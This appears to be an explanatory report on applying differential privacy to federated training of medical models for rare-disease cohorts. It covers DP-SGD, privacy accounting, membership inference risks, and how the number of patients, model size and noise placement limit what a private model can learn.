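# Differential privacy in federated medical model training: accuracy, fairness and exposure in rare-disease cohorts

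## Why rare-disease models are trained across hospitals, and what differential privacy promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held at several sites. The sites keep their records and exchange only model updates, which are the changes that local training makes to the model's parameters. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that any output of a computation is almost equally likely whether or not the input included one particular person's data. Developers obtain the guarantee by adding calibrated random noise, which reduces accuracy.

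Hardly any hospital sees enough patients with a rare disease to train a model alone, so there is a strong case for hospitals to train one together. But a patient who is one of twelve influences a model more than a patient who is one of twelve thousand, and the noise added for differential privacy has to hide that larger influence.

### Few patients, many hospitals

European Union law treats a disease as rare if it affects no more than 50 people in 100,000. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 set the limit at 200,000 people nationwide, which was then 86 per 100,000. Most rare diseases fall far below either threshold. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, analysed 3,585 diseases in Orphanet, a European reference database, and put 84.5% of them below one case per million people. That share depends on an assumption, because the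 literature offered only reports of single patients or families for 2,840 of the diseases, and the analysis placed all of these below one per million. But the 149 most common rare diseases account for roughly four-fifths of everyone affected.

"Rare" therefore covers cohorts of very different sizes. In the EU, with about 450 million inhabitants, a disease at the legal ceiling has some 225,000 patients, while a disease at one per million has 450. As of October 2025, the European Commission counted 1,606 specialised centres in 375 hospitals in its European Reference Networks, the cross-border groups that handle rare and complex conditions. If 450 patients were spread evenly across those hospitals, each would have little more than one. In practice, patients cluster because about 72% of rare diseases are genetic, some run in particular regions or populations, and patients are referred to the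 few doctors who know the condition. Member states noted in the World Health Assembly's *Enfermedades raras* (2025), the Spanish text of a resolution on rare diseases, that such specialists and centres are scarce and geographically dispersed. According to *European Reference Networks* (Graessner, Ripp and colleagues, 2026), the specialised centres reported supporting 416,234 patients in 2024. That averages about 260 per centre across all the conditions each one covers.

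Dividing common diseases into subtypes also creates new rare ones. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a paper on anal cancer, describes how molecular profiling divides a common tumour such as lung cancer into rarer ones, each with few patients spread over a wide area.

One remedy is a central database, such as the GestaltMatcher Database, which collects facial photographs of people with rare genetic syndromes, many of which produce characteristic features. In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images*, Ünal, Baykara and colleagues (2025) used 204 syndromes from the database that had at least seven images each. Only 11 had more than 100. Even an international collection therefore has only a few dozen images for most syndromes, and privacy concerns keep more hospitals from contributing.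 Ünal and colleagues read European data-protection law as allowing the transfer of such images only with the patient's explicit consent or for a compelling medical need.

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without transferring patient data. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* reports a real example for the collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of inherited muscle diseases. Two sites in two countries trained a shared model on microscopy images from 90 patients. The model classified patients by disease mechanism, whereas an earlier public model had only separated patients from controls.

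### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016 for training on mobile phones. One round of training among hospitals works as follows.

1. A central server sends every hospital the same current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, for an agreed number of passes through the data.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the difference between these and the parameters it received.
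4. The server averages the results, giving each hospital a weight proportional to its number of training patients.
5. The averaged model becomes the starting point for the next round.

If hospital *j* has n_j of the n training patients and ends its local training with parameters w_j, the new shared model is

w = Σ_j (n_j / n) · w_j.

Three hospitals with 60, 30 and 10 patients thus get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the smallest hospital has the only two patients with some syndrome, averaging multiplies what its local model learned from them by 0.1, and the shared model needs further rounds to learn it.

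The number of training rounds is a design choice. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes training with a single round, in which each site trains a complete model and the server averages the models once. In its experiments on records from three institutions, the benefit of more rounds tapered off at about five to ten. The shared model helped most where a site had little data of its own, and local training caught up as records accumulated. The study did not concern rare diseases, but a hospital with three patients who share a syndrome will probably always have little data on it.

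Federated training can reduce accuracy even before anyone adds noise. Ünal and colleagues split the GestaltMatcher images among 4, 8 and 16 simulated hospitals and kept at least 90% of the performance of a centrally trained model in every setting. The simulated hospitals were partitions of one curated database, so the result does not account for differences in cameras, record-keeping and diagnostic habits between real hospitals.

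### What can leak when the records stay put

Keeping records on site removes the risk that someone will copy or misuse a large central store, but information about patients can still leave the hospital. The survey *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* lists gradients (the directions in which training shifts the parameters), participation and model outputs as possible channels.

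The updates leak patient information because each hospital computes them from its patients' data. If a hospital has only one patient with a given syndrome, everything in its update that pushes the model towards that diagnosis comes from that patient's image. Secure aggregation, which Ünal and colleagues used, is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the hospitals' updates. It does not protect the finished model, which every participant receives and which may later reach outside users. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) state in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that federated learning provides no protection against attacks on fully trained models.

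The attack they studied is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model's training data included a given person's record. It works because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a university press release on the study, Georg Kaissis, one of its senior authors, says an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question (from a data theft, say), and computers running models trained on similar data.

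An attacker who already holds a patient's record can still learn a diagnosis by showing that the record was in a model's training data, if the patients in that data all share the diagnosis. In *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy*, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built a model called SCORPIO that uses routine blood tests and clinical data to predict whether a cancer patient will benefit from immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that lift restraints on the immune system. A routine blood count does not show that someone has cancer, but Yoo and colleagues trained SCORPIO on patients receiving these drugs for cancer. Anyone who can show that a person's blood test was in the training data therefore learns that the person has or had cancer. Knolle and colleagues use SCORPIO as their example of membership in a training set acting as a proxy for a diagnosis, but they did not report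 attacking the model.

Confirming that someone's data was in a training set can reveal more when the disease is rare. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, an outsider who knows nothing else about someone starts from that probability, and confirmed membership in a cohort made up only of patients with the disease raises it to certainty. If k of the n patients in the training set have the disease, membership by itself raises the probability only to k/n. Training sets that cover several rare conditions fall in between. A person confirmed among the GestaltMatcher training images would have one of 204 syndromes, but membership alone would not show which. Including healthy controls weakens the inference further. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that membership may reveal that a person has a condition or that doctors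 evaluated them for it, and that the severity of the harm depends on how much the attacker learns beyond what they already knew.

Such a disclosure can harm patients even after they recover. Moritz Knolle, the study's first author, gives the hypothetical case of a cancer patient who donated data to research, recovered, and years later applied for supplementary private insurance. An insurer who learned that the applicant's data was in the dataset could charge a higher premium, and the applicant might never find out why.

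### The (ε, δ) definition

Differential privacy addresses this kind of inference directly. Call two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one of them also contains a particular person's data. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

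The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. The probabilities come from the noise inside the algorithm, and the guarantee holds however unusual the patients are. S can be any set of outcomes, such as "all models that would lead an insurer to raise this applicant's premium". With δ negligible, taking part can multiply the probability of that outcome by at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and by at most 2.72 when ε = 1. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

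The second number, δ, is a small allowance on top of the ratio. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes δ as the probability that the guarantee may not hold. This is a simplification, because although an algorithm that stays within the ratio except with probability δ satisfies the definition, so do some algorithms that exceed the ratio more often by small amounts. An algorithm that published each patient's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. If δ were 1/n, where n is the number of patients, this algorithm would expose one patient on average, so practitioners usually want δ well below 1/n.

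The definition closely fits membership inference. Knolle and colleagues describe a successful attacker as one who can reliably tell apart two models that are identical except for the presence of the target record in the training data. DP limits how well anyone can distinguish them, whatever method they use. Because the inequality must hold for every neighbouring pair, this limit applies equally to the most unusual and the most ordinary patient in the dataset. A guarantee that held only on average would do little to protect someone who may be the only person in a federation with a given syndrome.

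A federation can choose whether its privacy guarantee covers each record, each patient or each hospital. Many patients contribute several scans or blood tests, so a guarantee for each record is weaker than one for each patient.

### Noise, repetition and reuse

The usual way to meet the definition in model training is the Gaussian mechanism. Its designer first works out the sensitivity of a calculation, the furthest its result can move when one person's data enter or leave, and then adds noise from a bell-shaped normal distribution in proportion to it. Write σ for the noise's standard deviation divided by the sensitivity. For ε below 1, it is enough that

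σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain condition. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7, which is under 1% of a count of 1,200 but nearly as large as a count of 12. The protection is the same in both cases because the noise depends on how much one patient can change the count, not on how many patients are counted.

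A model update has no natural limit of this kind, because an unusual image can change the parameters by a large amount. DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, therefore caps each example's contribution to the update before adding noise to it. The patient records themselves are unchanged, although the press release from TUM describes small modifications to the training data.

Training takes many steps, and each one uses up some privacy. Under the simplest composition rule, the budgets add up, so two releases with budgets (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). A more exact rule for Gaussian noise is that T releases, each with noise σ, disclose no more than a single release with noise σ/√T. Averaging 100 noisy answers to the same question leaves a tenth of the noise, so an algorithm with 100 steps needs ten times the noise per step to give the protection of one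 step. Privacy losses also accumulate across projects. Successive research consortia studying a very rare disease may recruit the same few patients, and the losses from their separate models add up even if each model looks safe by itself.

Differential privacy survives post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output without going back to the protected data satisfies the same guarantee. A server can average private updates, an engineer can compress the finished model, and an attacker can combine it with stolen records and any amount of computing power, all without weakening the guarantee. But if a clinic adapts a private model to its own patients with ordinary training, differential privacy still protects the original participants but not the clinic's patients.

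### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what a computation's output reveals. It does not secure the hospital's own database, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that attackers can often get sensitive information more easily through a large-scale breach than through the model.

Relatives are harder to protect, and they are a common case because many rare diseases are genetic. Suppose a brother and sister with the same inherited syndrome are both in the training set. A per-patient guarantee compares training with and without one sibling's data. Removing both siblings takes two steps between neighbouring datasets, so the bound for the pair uses 2ε instead of ε, and δ grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε. The guarantee weakens further as more members of a family are included.

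DP also does not hide facts about a disease that hold whether or not a given patient took part. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's 2014 textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, uses the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, but this would have happened even without that smoker's data. Similarly, a model that has learned which facial features go with a syndrome lets a stranger use a photograph to guess the diagnosis of someone who never contributed an image. The model is meant to recognise the syndrome in new faces, and no privacy budget prevents that use.

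In a very small cohort, facts about the disease are hard to separate from facts about its patients. If a hundred patients share a facial pattern, it remains in the data when any one of them withdraws. But if only one patient in the training data has the pattern, removing that patient removes it too. The pattern then counts as information about that person under differential privacy, and a model trained with a strong privacy guarantee cannot reliably learn it.

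## How DP-SGD works, and why its cost depends on the number of similar patients

The number of patients who must share a pattern before a private model can learn it depends on how DP-SGD sets its noise. DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a small batch of examples and shifts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the errors on that batch. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave the private version its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. DP-SGD adds noise during each training step because one record's influence on a single step is much easier to bound than its influence on the finished parameters. They explain that, in general, nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move the finished parameters of a neural network, and noise set for the worst case would ruin the model.

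### One training step

Each step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. The algorithm picks each training record independently with probability q, the sampling rate. With n records, the batch holds qn of them on average.
2. For every record i in the batch it computes a separate gradient g_i, a list of d numbers, one for each trainable parameter. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, so standard software does not keep these individual ones, and computing them costs extra time and memory.
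3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than the clipping norm C, replacing g_i with g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, and to each of the d entries of the sum it adds an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size qn and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

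With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the patient is. This bound is the sensitivity that the Gaussian mechanism needs, and the noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C.

The clipping norm C does not affect the strength of the guarantee, because the noise scales with it. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the sampling rate, the number of steps T and the noise relative to C as the factors that matter. C does affect accuracy. If it is too small, the sum of the clipped gradients may point in a quite different direction from the unclipped sum, and if it is too large, the algorithm adds more noise than necessary. Abadi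 and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients. Strictly speaking, developers would have to obtain that median from public data or by a differentially private calculation, since it also depends on the patients' data.

DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the expected batch size. It doesn't use the actual batch size because that may itself leak information (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024, *Subsampling is not Magic*). In their review of medical studies, Mohammadi and colleagues instead write the algorithm with noise of standard deviation σC added to the average, which, taken literally, would mean 128 times as much noise for a batch of 128. A published value of σ is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states where the noise is added.

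The noise in a single step can easily exceed the signal. Take a batch of 100 patients, a model with 1,000 parameters, C = 1 and σ = 4. The sum of the clipped gradients has length at most 100. Each parameter receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 4, so the total noise has length about 4 × √1,000, or 126. Training still works because gradients that keep pointing the same way add up in proportion to the number of steps, while noise that is independent at each step grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps, the signal could have length up to 10,000, compared with about 1,265 for the noise.

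### Why batch normalisation has to go

Clipping limits a patient's influence to C only if that patient's data doesn't affect other patients' gradients. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, breaks this condition because it rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Removing one patient therefore alters the other patients' gradients, and the sum of the clipped gradients can change by more than C.

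Developers therefore replace or remove batch normalisation layers. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a chest X-ray network with group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image over groups of the network's internal channels. Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021), in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, built software that removes batch normalisation automatically. Group normalisation is the most common choice among the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, but many of those studies do not report which normalisation they used, and the review found no systematic comparison of the alternatives.

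### Adding up the privacy loss

Training can take tens of thousands of steps. Adding up their privacy budgets gives a valid but very pessimistic total, because it assumes that the noise helps the attacker at every step. Privacy accounting calculates a more exact total.

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which treats privacy loss as a random quantity. This loss is the logarithm of how many times more probable an outcome is with a patient's data than without it. The accountant bounds the moments of the loss (averages that give increasing weight to large losses), sums the logarithms of these bounds over the training steps, and converts the total into ε and δ only at the end. With a sampling rate of 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps. The best earlier general rule gives ε = 9.34 for the same training.

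Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed, turns essentially the same calculation into a privacy definition of its own. It measures the difference between training with and without a patient by the Rényi divergence, a family of distances indexed by an order α. These distances add up exactly from step to step. If every step uses all the records, T steps with noise σ have a divergence of αT/(2σ²), which converts to

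ε = αT/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the accountant picks the α that makes ε smallest. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) works out the case of random batches. Recent work has also begun to put the theory into machine-checkable form: *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) sets out the definition and the result for Gaussian noise in the language of a proof assistant.

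The third method, Gaussian differential privacy, starts from the attacker's task. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call an algorithm μ-private if detecting one person's presence is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. One step with all records and noise σ has μ = 1/σ. Since T steps disclose as much as one with noise σ/√T, together they have exactly

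μ = √T / σ.

One value of μ stands for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, which satisfy

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives ε of about 4.4. The Rényi formula gives about 5.3 for the same noise. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

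With random batches, the Gaussian parameter has a simple approximation. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For Abadi and colleagues' settings, this formula gives a μ of about 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 instead of 1.26. Results can differ considerably between methods. The table compares pairs of results for identical settings, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

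| Training | Looser method | Tighter method |
|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues, 100 passes through the data | 9.34 (strong composition) | 1.26 (moments accountant) |
| Abadi and colleagues, 400 passes | 24.22 (strong composition) | 2.55 (moments accountant) |
| Bu and colleagues, handwritten digits, σ = 0.7 | 7.10 (moments accountant) | 5.07 (Gaussian) |
| Ziller and colleagues, chest X-rays of children | 0.64 (Rényi) | 0.52 (Gaussian) |
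| Ziller and colleagues, liver CT scans | 0.35 (Rényi) | 0.12 (Gaussian) |

The patients in the liver-scan study had the same protection whichever ε the study reported. Two medical studies may therefore report different values of ε only because they calculated it differently. Mohammadi and colleagues tabulate 29 medical applications of DP-SGD, of which 14 used Rényi accounting, six used the moments accountant and one used Gaussian accounting. The table gives no method for the other eight.

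Bu and colleagues' formula is exact only in the limit of very many steps that each reveal very little. For a finite run, it is an approximation, not a proven bound. Numerical accountants, which newer software uses, avoid this problem by computing the privacy loss of a sampled run almost exactly.

In practice, developers work backwards from the privacy budget to the noise level σ. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fixed the target budget, the sampling rate and the number of steps, then calculated the σ that would use up the budget on the last step. The total privacy loss should also include trial runs. If developers train ten versions on the same patients to find the best learning rate, the simplest valid method is to add up the losses from all ten, though Abadi and colleagues note that other methods give a smaller total when only the best version matters.

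### What random batches change

A patient left out of a batch loses no privacy in that step, so small random batches need less noise per step for the same guarantee. But each patient also takes part in fewer steps and so contributes less to training, which offsets most of the benefit.

Räisä and colleagues proved that as the number of training steps grows, the σ needed for a given privacy budget becomes proportional to the sampling rate q. To estimate the gradient of the whole dataset from a batch, the algorithm scales the batch's gradient up by 1/q, which scales up the noise as well. In long runs, the effective noise σ/q therefore stays the same whatever the batch size. Large batches still do better because their gradients vary less with the choice of records. In shorter runs, large batches also lower the effective noise.

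Small batches waste privacy budget, especially when σ is low. In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) varied the sampling rate and the noise together in a fixed ratio. The privacy budget hardly changed while σ was above 2 but rose steeply below that, an effect they call a privacy wall. Bu and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern. At σ = 2, μ is 7% higher than q√T/σ, while at σ = 0.5 it is almost four times as high. Raising the batch size and the noise together avoids this but takes more computing time. One earlier private training run on a large image dataset, which Sander and colleagues wanted to reproduce, took four days on 32 high-end processors. A rare-disease federation with a few hundred patients could use all of them in every step.

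When a dataset is large, few batches include any patients from a rare cohort. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on 153,502 chest X-rays for 150 passes through the data, with an expected batch size of 128. That is about 180,000 steps, and each image is used in about 150 of them. If five of the images showed some rare finding, only one step in 240 would include any of them, but all 180,000 steps would add noise to the parameters that represent the finding.

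The accounting also assumes that the algorithm draws each record independently. Abadi and colleagues assumed this to simplify the analysis, but their software shuffled the records and split them into batches, which is faster. The two schemes have different privacy guarantees, so an ε calculated for one may not be valid for the other. This is true even though *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that, for one pass through the data, both have the same worst-case limit up to a constant factor.

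### The signal from k patients

How much a private model can learn from a cohort depends on the cohort's largest possible effect on the parameters relative to the noise. The estimate below is this report's own calculation, not a published result. The closest precedent is in Sander and colleagues' paper, which compares the signal from one example with the noise in a one-parameter model. The estimate here uses the signal from k patients and a model with d parameters.

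Suppose that training uses all n patients in every step, with one record for each, and that the algorithm adds noise once, to the sum over all hospitals. (If each hospital adds its own noise, the total may be larger.)

1. The privacy loss over T steps is μ = √T/σ.
2. After clipping, each patient contributes a gradient of length at most C. If k patients with the same condition all push the model in the same direction at every step, together they contribute at most kCT.
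3. Each parameter accumulates noise with a standard deviation of σC√T. Over d parameters the noise has a length of about σC√(Td).
4. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

kCT / (σC√(Td)) = k√T / (σ√d) = kμ/√d.

The clipping norm, the number of steps and σ affect the result only through μ. The number of patients, n, cancels because dividing the sum by n shrinks the cohort's contribution and the noise by the same factor. With μ = 1, the highest possible ratios are as follows.

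| Patients with the condition (k) | Trainable parameters (d) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 158 |
| 50 | 4.9 million | 0.02 |

The last row uses the size of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' chest X-ray network. Signal and noise are equal when k = √d/μ. At μ = 1, that is 32 patients for the small model and about 2,200 for the large one.

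The same limit holds when batches are sampled at random. With a sampling rate q, the cohort's expected signal falls to qkCT and its ratio to the noise becomes kq√T/(σ√d). In Bu and colleagues' formula, μ is always somewhat larger than q√T/σ, so the ratio stays below kμ/√d.

Because n cancels out, a larger dataset improves a group's ratio at a given μ only if it includes more patients from that group. Sander and colleagues found that doubling the dataset, with well-chosen settings, halved ε and also improved accuracy, but their extra data came from the same mix of images, so the number of examples of every kind doubled too. Suppose instead that a federation with 50 patients who share a syndrome recruits 10,000 more patients with common conditions. It can then lower μ with little loss of accuracy on the common conditions, or keep μ and diagnose those conditions better. The 50 patients still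 have the same k and d, so their ratio improves only if the federation accepts a higher μ. To improve it without weakening the privacy guarantee, the federation would have to find more patients with the syndrome or use their data to train fewer parameters.

The product kμ also appears in the theory of group privacy. Dong and colleagues proved that an algorithm with parameter μ for one person guarantees only kμ for a group of k, and that in general no better bound is possible. At μ = 1, the guarantee for a group of six is 6, which means an attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates can both be as low as 0.1%. The weaker guarantee for groups gives families less protection, but learning depends on it, since a model that recognises a syndrome has in effect detected that a group of patients with the syndrome was in the data. DP-SGD can hide each patient and still learn from the group only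 when k is large enough for kμ to be large while μ is small, and with a handful of patients kμ is not much larger than μ.

### Where the estimate is too harsh or too generous

The formula's main weakness is that it treats all noise as equally harmful. A network with millions of parameters has many directions in which a small shift hardly changes any diagnosis, so noise in those directions does little damage. If the syndrome depends on only r directions, the relevant ratio is closer to kμ/√r. With k = 50, the ratio would be 50 for a single direction, compared with 0.02 when all 4.9 million directions count. Experiments are needed to find where a real network falls between these extremes.

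Experiments give some reason to doubt the pessimistic end. Abadi and colleagues varied the width of a network that recognises handwritten digits while holding the privacy budget at ε = 2. Accuracy did not fall as the network got wider, although by the formula it should have. The researchers suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better, but say this needs more analysis. Their standard network reached 95% accuracy at that budget. It had about 70,000 weights and was trained on some 6,000 images of each digit. Since ε = 2 corresponds to μ of about 0.5, the formula gives a ratio of roughly 11 for each digit. That is consistent with the high accuracy, but it hardly tests the formula, because no digit is rare.

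A network learns general features, such as the edges of a lung or the outline of a face, from all its patients. Only the features that set a rare condition apart have to come from the k patients who have it. A condition that resembles a common one may therefore need fewer patients than the formula suggests, and one with a unique appearance may need more. Pretraining on public data helps further because the network can learn general features from it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

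Other simplifications make the formula overestimate the patients' combined contribution. The total reaches the limit kCT only if all k patients' gradients point in exactly the same direction and have length C at every step. Patients with the same diagnosis differ, so their gradients partly cancel. Gradients also tend to shrink as the model gets better at recognising the condition, so each patient contributes less than C in later steps while the noise stays the same. If some patients contribute several records and the guarantee covers whole patients, the algorithm has to clip each patient's records jointly, so each record has less weight.

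So kμ/√d cannot predict the accuracy of a particular model, but it is more useful for comparisons. Having ten times as many patients with the condition, or a μ ten times as high, has the same effect as training a hundredth as many parameters.

### Limits that hold for every algorithm

DP-SGD might be a poor way to learn from small cohorts, but several results in theoretical computer science and statistics set a minimum sample size or a minimum error for any differentially private algorithm.

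*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) studies the task of reporting, for each of d yes-or-no attributes, the share of people who have it, to within a fixed margin of error. The proof uses codes designed to deter piracy. A publisher hides a different code in each customer's copy, so that if several customers combine their copies, the result can still be traced to at least one of them. If patients' attributes form such a code, accurate answers about all d attributes would reveal that a particular person is in the dataset, which differential privacy forbids. A code for n people needs a length of roughly n², so any private algorithm that answers accurately needs data from at least about √d people, up to logarithmic factors. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) proves a related bound by combining these codes with group privacy, the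 same property that turns μ into kμ.

The minimum sample size of √d has the same form as the break-even point k = √d/μ. In these theorems the sample is the whole dataset, but the results extend to a rare cohort if the other n − k patients carry no information about the features being learned. Even if those patients' records were public and fixed, the algorithm would still have to protect the k patients, and it could learn the features only from them. The minimum therefore applies to k, and adding patients with other diseases does not help to meet it.

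The error that privacy adds grows quickly as a cohort shrinks. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014) considers estimating the average of d measurements from a sample of n people. Without privacy, the squared error is proportional to 1/n. When δ is very small, privacy adds a minimum error proportional to d²/(n²ε²). Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and ε = 1, a sample of 500 people has an ordinary error of 0.002 and a privacy error of 0.0004. With 50 people, the ordinary error is 10 times larger, at 0.02, and the privacy error is 100 times larger, at 0.04.

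Another algorithm could not do much better at this task. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) derives lower bounds on the error of private averages and linear regression. For averages of bounded measurements, it shows that limiting each value and adding Gaussian noise, much as DP-SGD does with gradients, reaches the best possible rate of convergence.

These theorems do not rule out a private diagnostic model for 50 patients. They apply to algorithms that must estimate all d quantities accurately, even on the worst-case dataset, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a few combinations of features. The algorithm in the proofs also has no outside knowledge. Developers can therefore serve a small cohort better at the same level of privacy in two ways. They can reduce the number of things the model has to learn from those patients, or let it learn them from data that the guarantee does not have to protect.

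## Where the noise is added in a federation, and whom it protects

The ratio kμ/√d assumes that noise is added once, to the sum of all hospitals' updates. Anyone who handles the updates before the noise is added can learn about the patients behind them. A federation that does not want to depend on a trusted server can have each hospital add its own noise, but the total noise may then be several times larger. The federation also has to decide whether the noise should hide one image, one patient or an entire hospital.

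### Three places for the noise

*DisAgg* (2026), a paper on secure aggregation, distinguishes central, local and distributed differential privacy. The three differ in who sees a patient's contribution before noise is added.

With central noise, each hospital sends the server the sum of its patients' clipped gradients. The server combines these sums, adds noise with standard deviation σC and returns the result. Other hospitals and outside users see only the noisy result, but the server sees every hospital's exact sum, so patients have to trust it.

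With full noise at each site, every hospital adds noise with standard deviation σC to its own sum before sending it. Patients then have to trust only the hospital that already holds their records. Lowy and Razaviyayn's *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) argues that this design suits medical federations. *DisAgg* would class this as local differential privacy, but Lowy and Razaviyayn reserve that name for a stricter design in which patients randomise their own test results before even their doctor sees them. They think the stricter design reduces accuracy needlessly, since patients usually trust their own hospital.

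With shared noise, each of M hospitals adds noise with standard deviation σC/√M, and secure aggregation reveals only the total to the server. The variances of independent noise add up, as *DP-Hype* (2025) explains for this case, so the total noise has variance σ²C², the same as a trusted server would have added. Patients no longer have to trust the server, but they depend on the cryptography and on the other hospitals, which must add their shares of the noise and keep them secret.

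### The √M penalty

If M hospitals each add full noise, the total noise has a variance of Mσ²C² and a standard deviation of √M·σC. The patients' signal stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio for a cohort of k falls from kμ/√d to kμ/√(Md). With 16 hospitals the noise is four times as large, and 50 patients have the same ratio that about 12 would have if the noise were added only once.

| Design, with 16 equal hospitals | Whom patients rely on besides their own hospital | Noise in the sum | Weight of 50 patients |
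|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise | The server | σC | 50 |
| Shared noise | The cryptography and the other hospitals | σC | 50 |
| Full noise at each site | Nobody | 4σC | about 12 |
| Each hospital trains alone | Nobody | σC per hospital | about 3 |

Some of the extra noise does protect patients. The finished model contains the noise of all 16 hospitals, so the guarantee against an outsider who sees only that model is μ/4. The guarantee against the server is μ, because the server sees each hospital's update separately. If outsiders are the only threat, the federation is therefore adding more noise than it needs.

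Hospitals may still gain from joining because, as the last row of the table shows, a hospital that trains alone has about three of the 50 patients and the same amount of noise. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, found this effect in sensor data for recognising passing vehicles. Without noise, sites did better with their own models than with a shared one because their data differed, but with full noise at each site the shared model could do better because averaging cancelled part of the noise. Sites lost some of this benefit when they then adapted the shared model to their own data, still with noise. Joining causes a hospital no additional privacy loss, since its updates already satisfy its own guarantee.

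At least for simple models, no algorithm can avoid the extra error that comes from not trusting the server. Lowy and Razaviyayn studied training problems with a convex error function, such as logistic regression, in which M hospitals each have m patients from the same population. When patients trust only their own hospital, privacy adds an error proportional to √d/(εm√M). The added error is √M times smaller, proportional to √d/(εmM), with either a trusted server or a shuffler, a service that mixes up the hospitals' messages so that the server cannot tell who sent which. Lowy and Razaviyayn proved matching lower bounds, so under the same conditions these errors can be reduced only by constants and logarithmic factors.

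Their bounds also show that full noise at each site does little harm when d is below roughly mε², where m is the number of patients in one hospital, not in the whole federation. With ε = 1, a hospital with 20 patients could therefore train a model with roughly 20 parameters with little harm from the noise. That might be enough for a risk score based on blood tests, but not for an image network.

In *Dopamine*, Malekzadeh, Hasircioglu and colleagues (2021) compared the designs on photographs of the retina. They divided 2,931 training images among 10 simulated hospitals and trained a small network to grade diabetic eye disease. With shared noise, the privacy budget came very close to that of central training. To reach the same budget with full noise, each hospital would have had to add ten times the variance, and the researchers found that the model could then learn nothing. Each hospital had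 293 images, far more than most would have for a rare disease.

### What shared noise depends on

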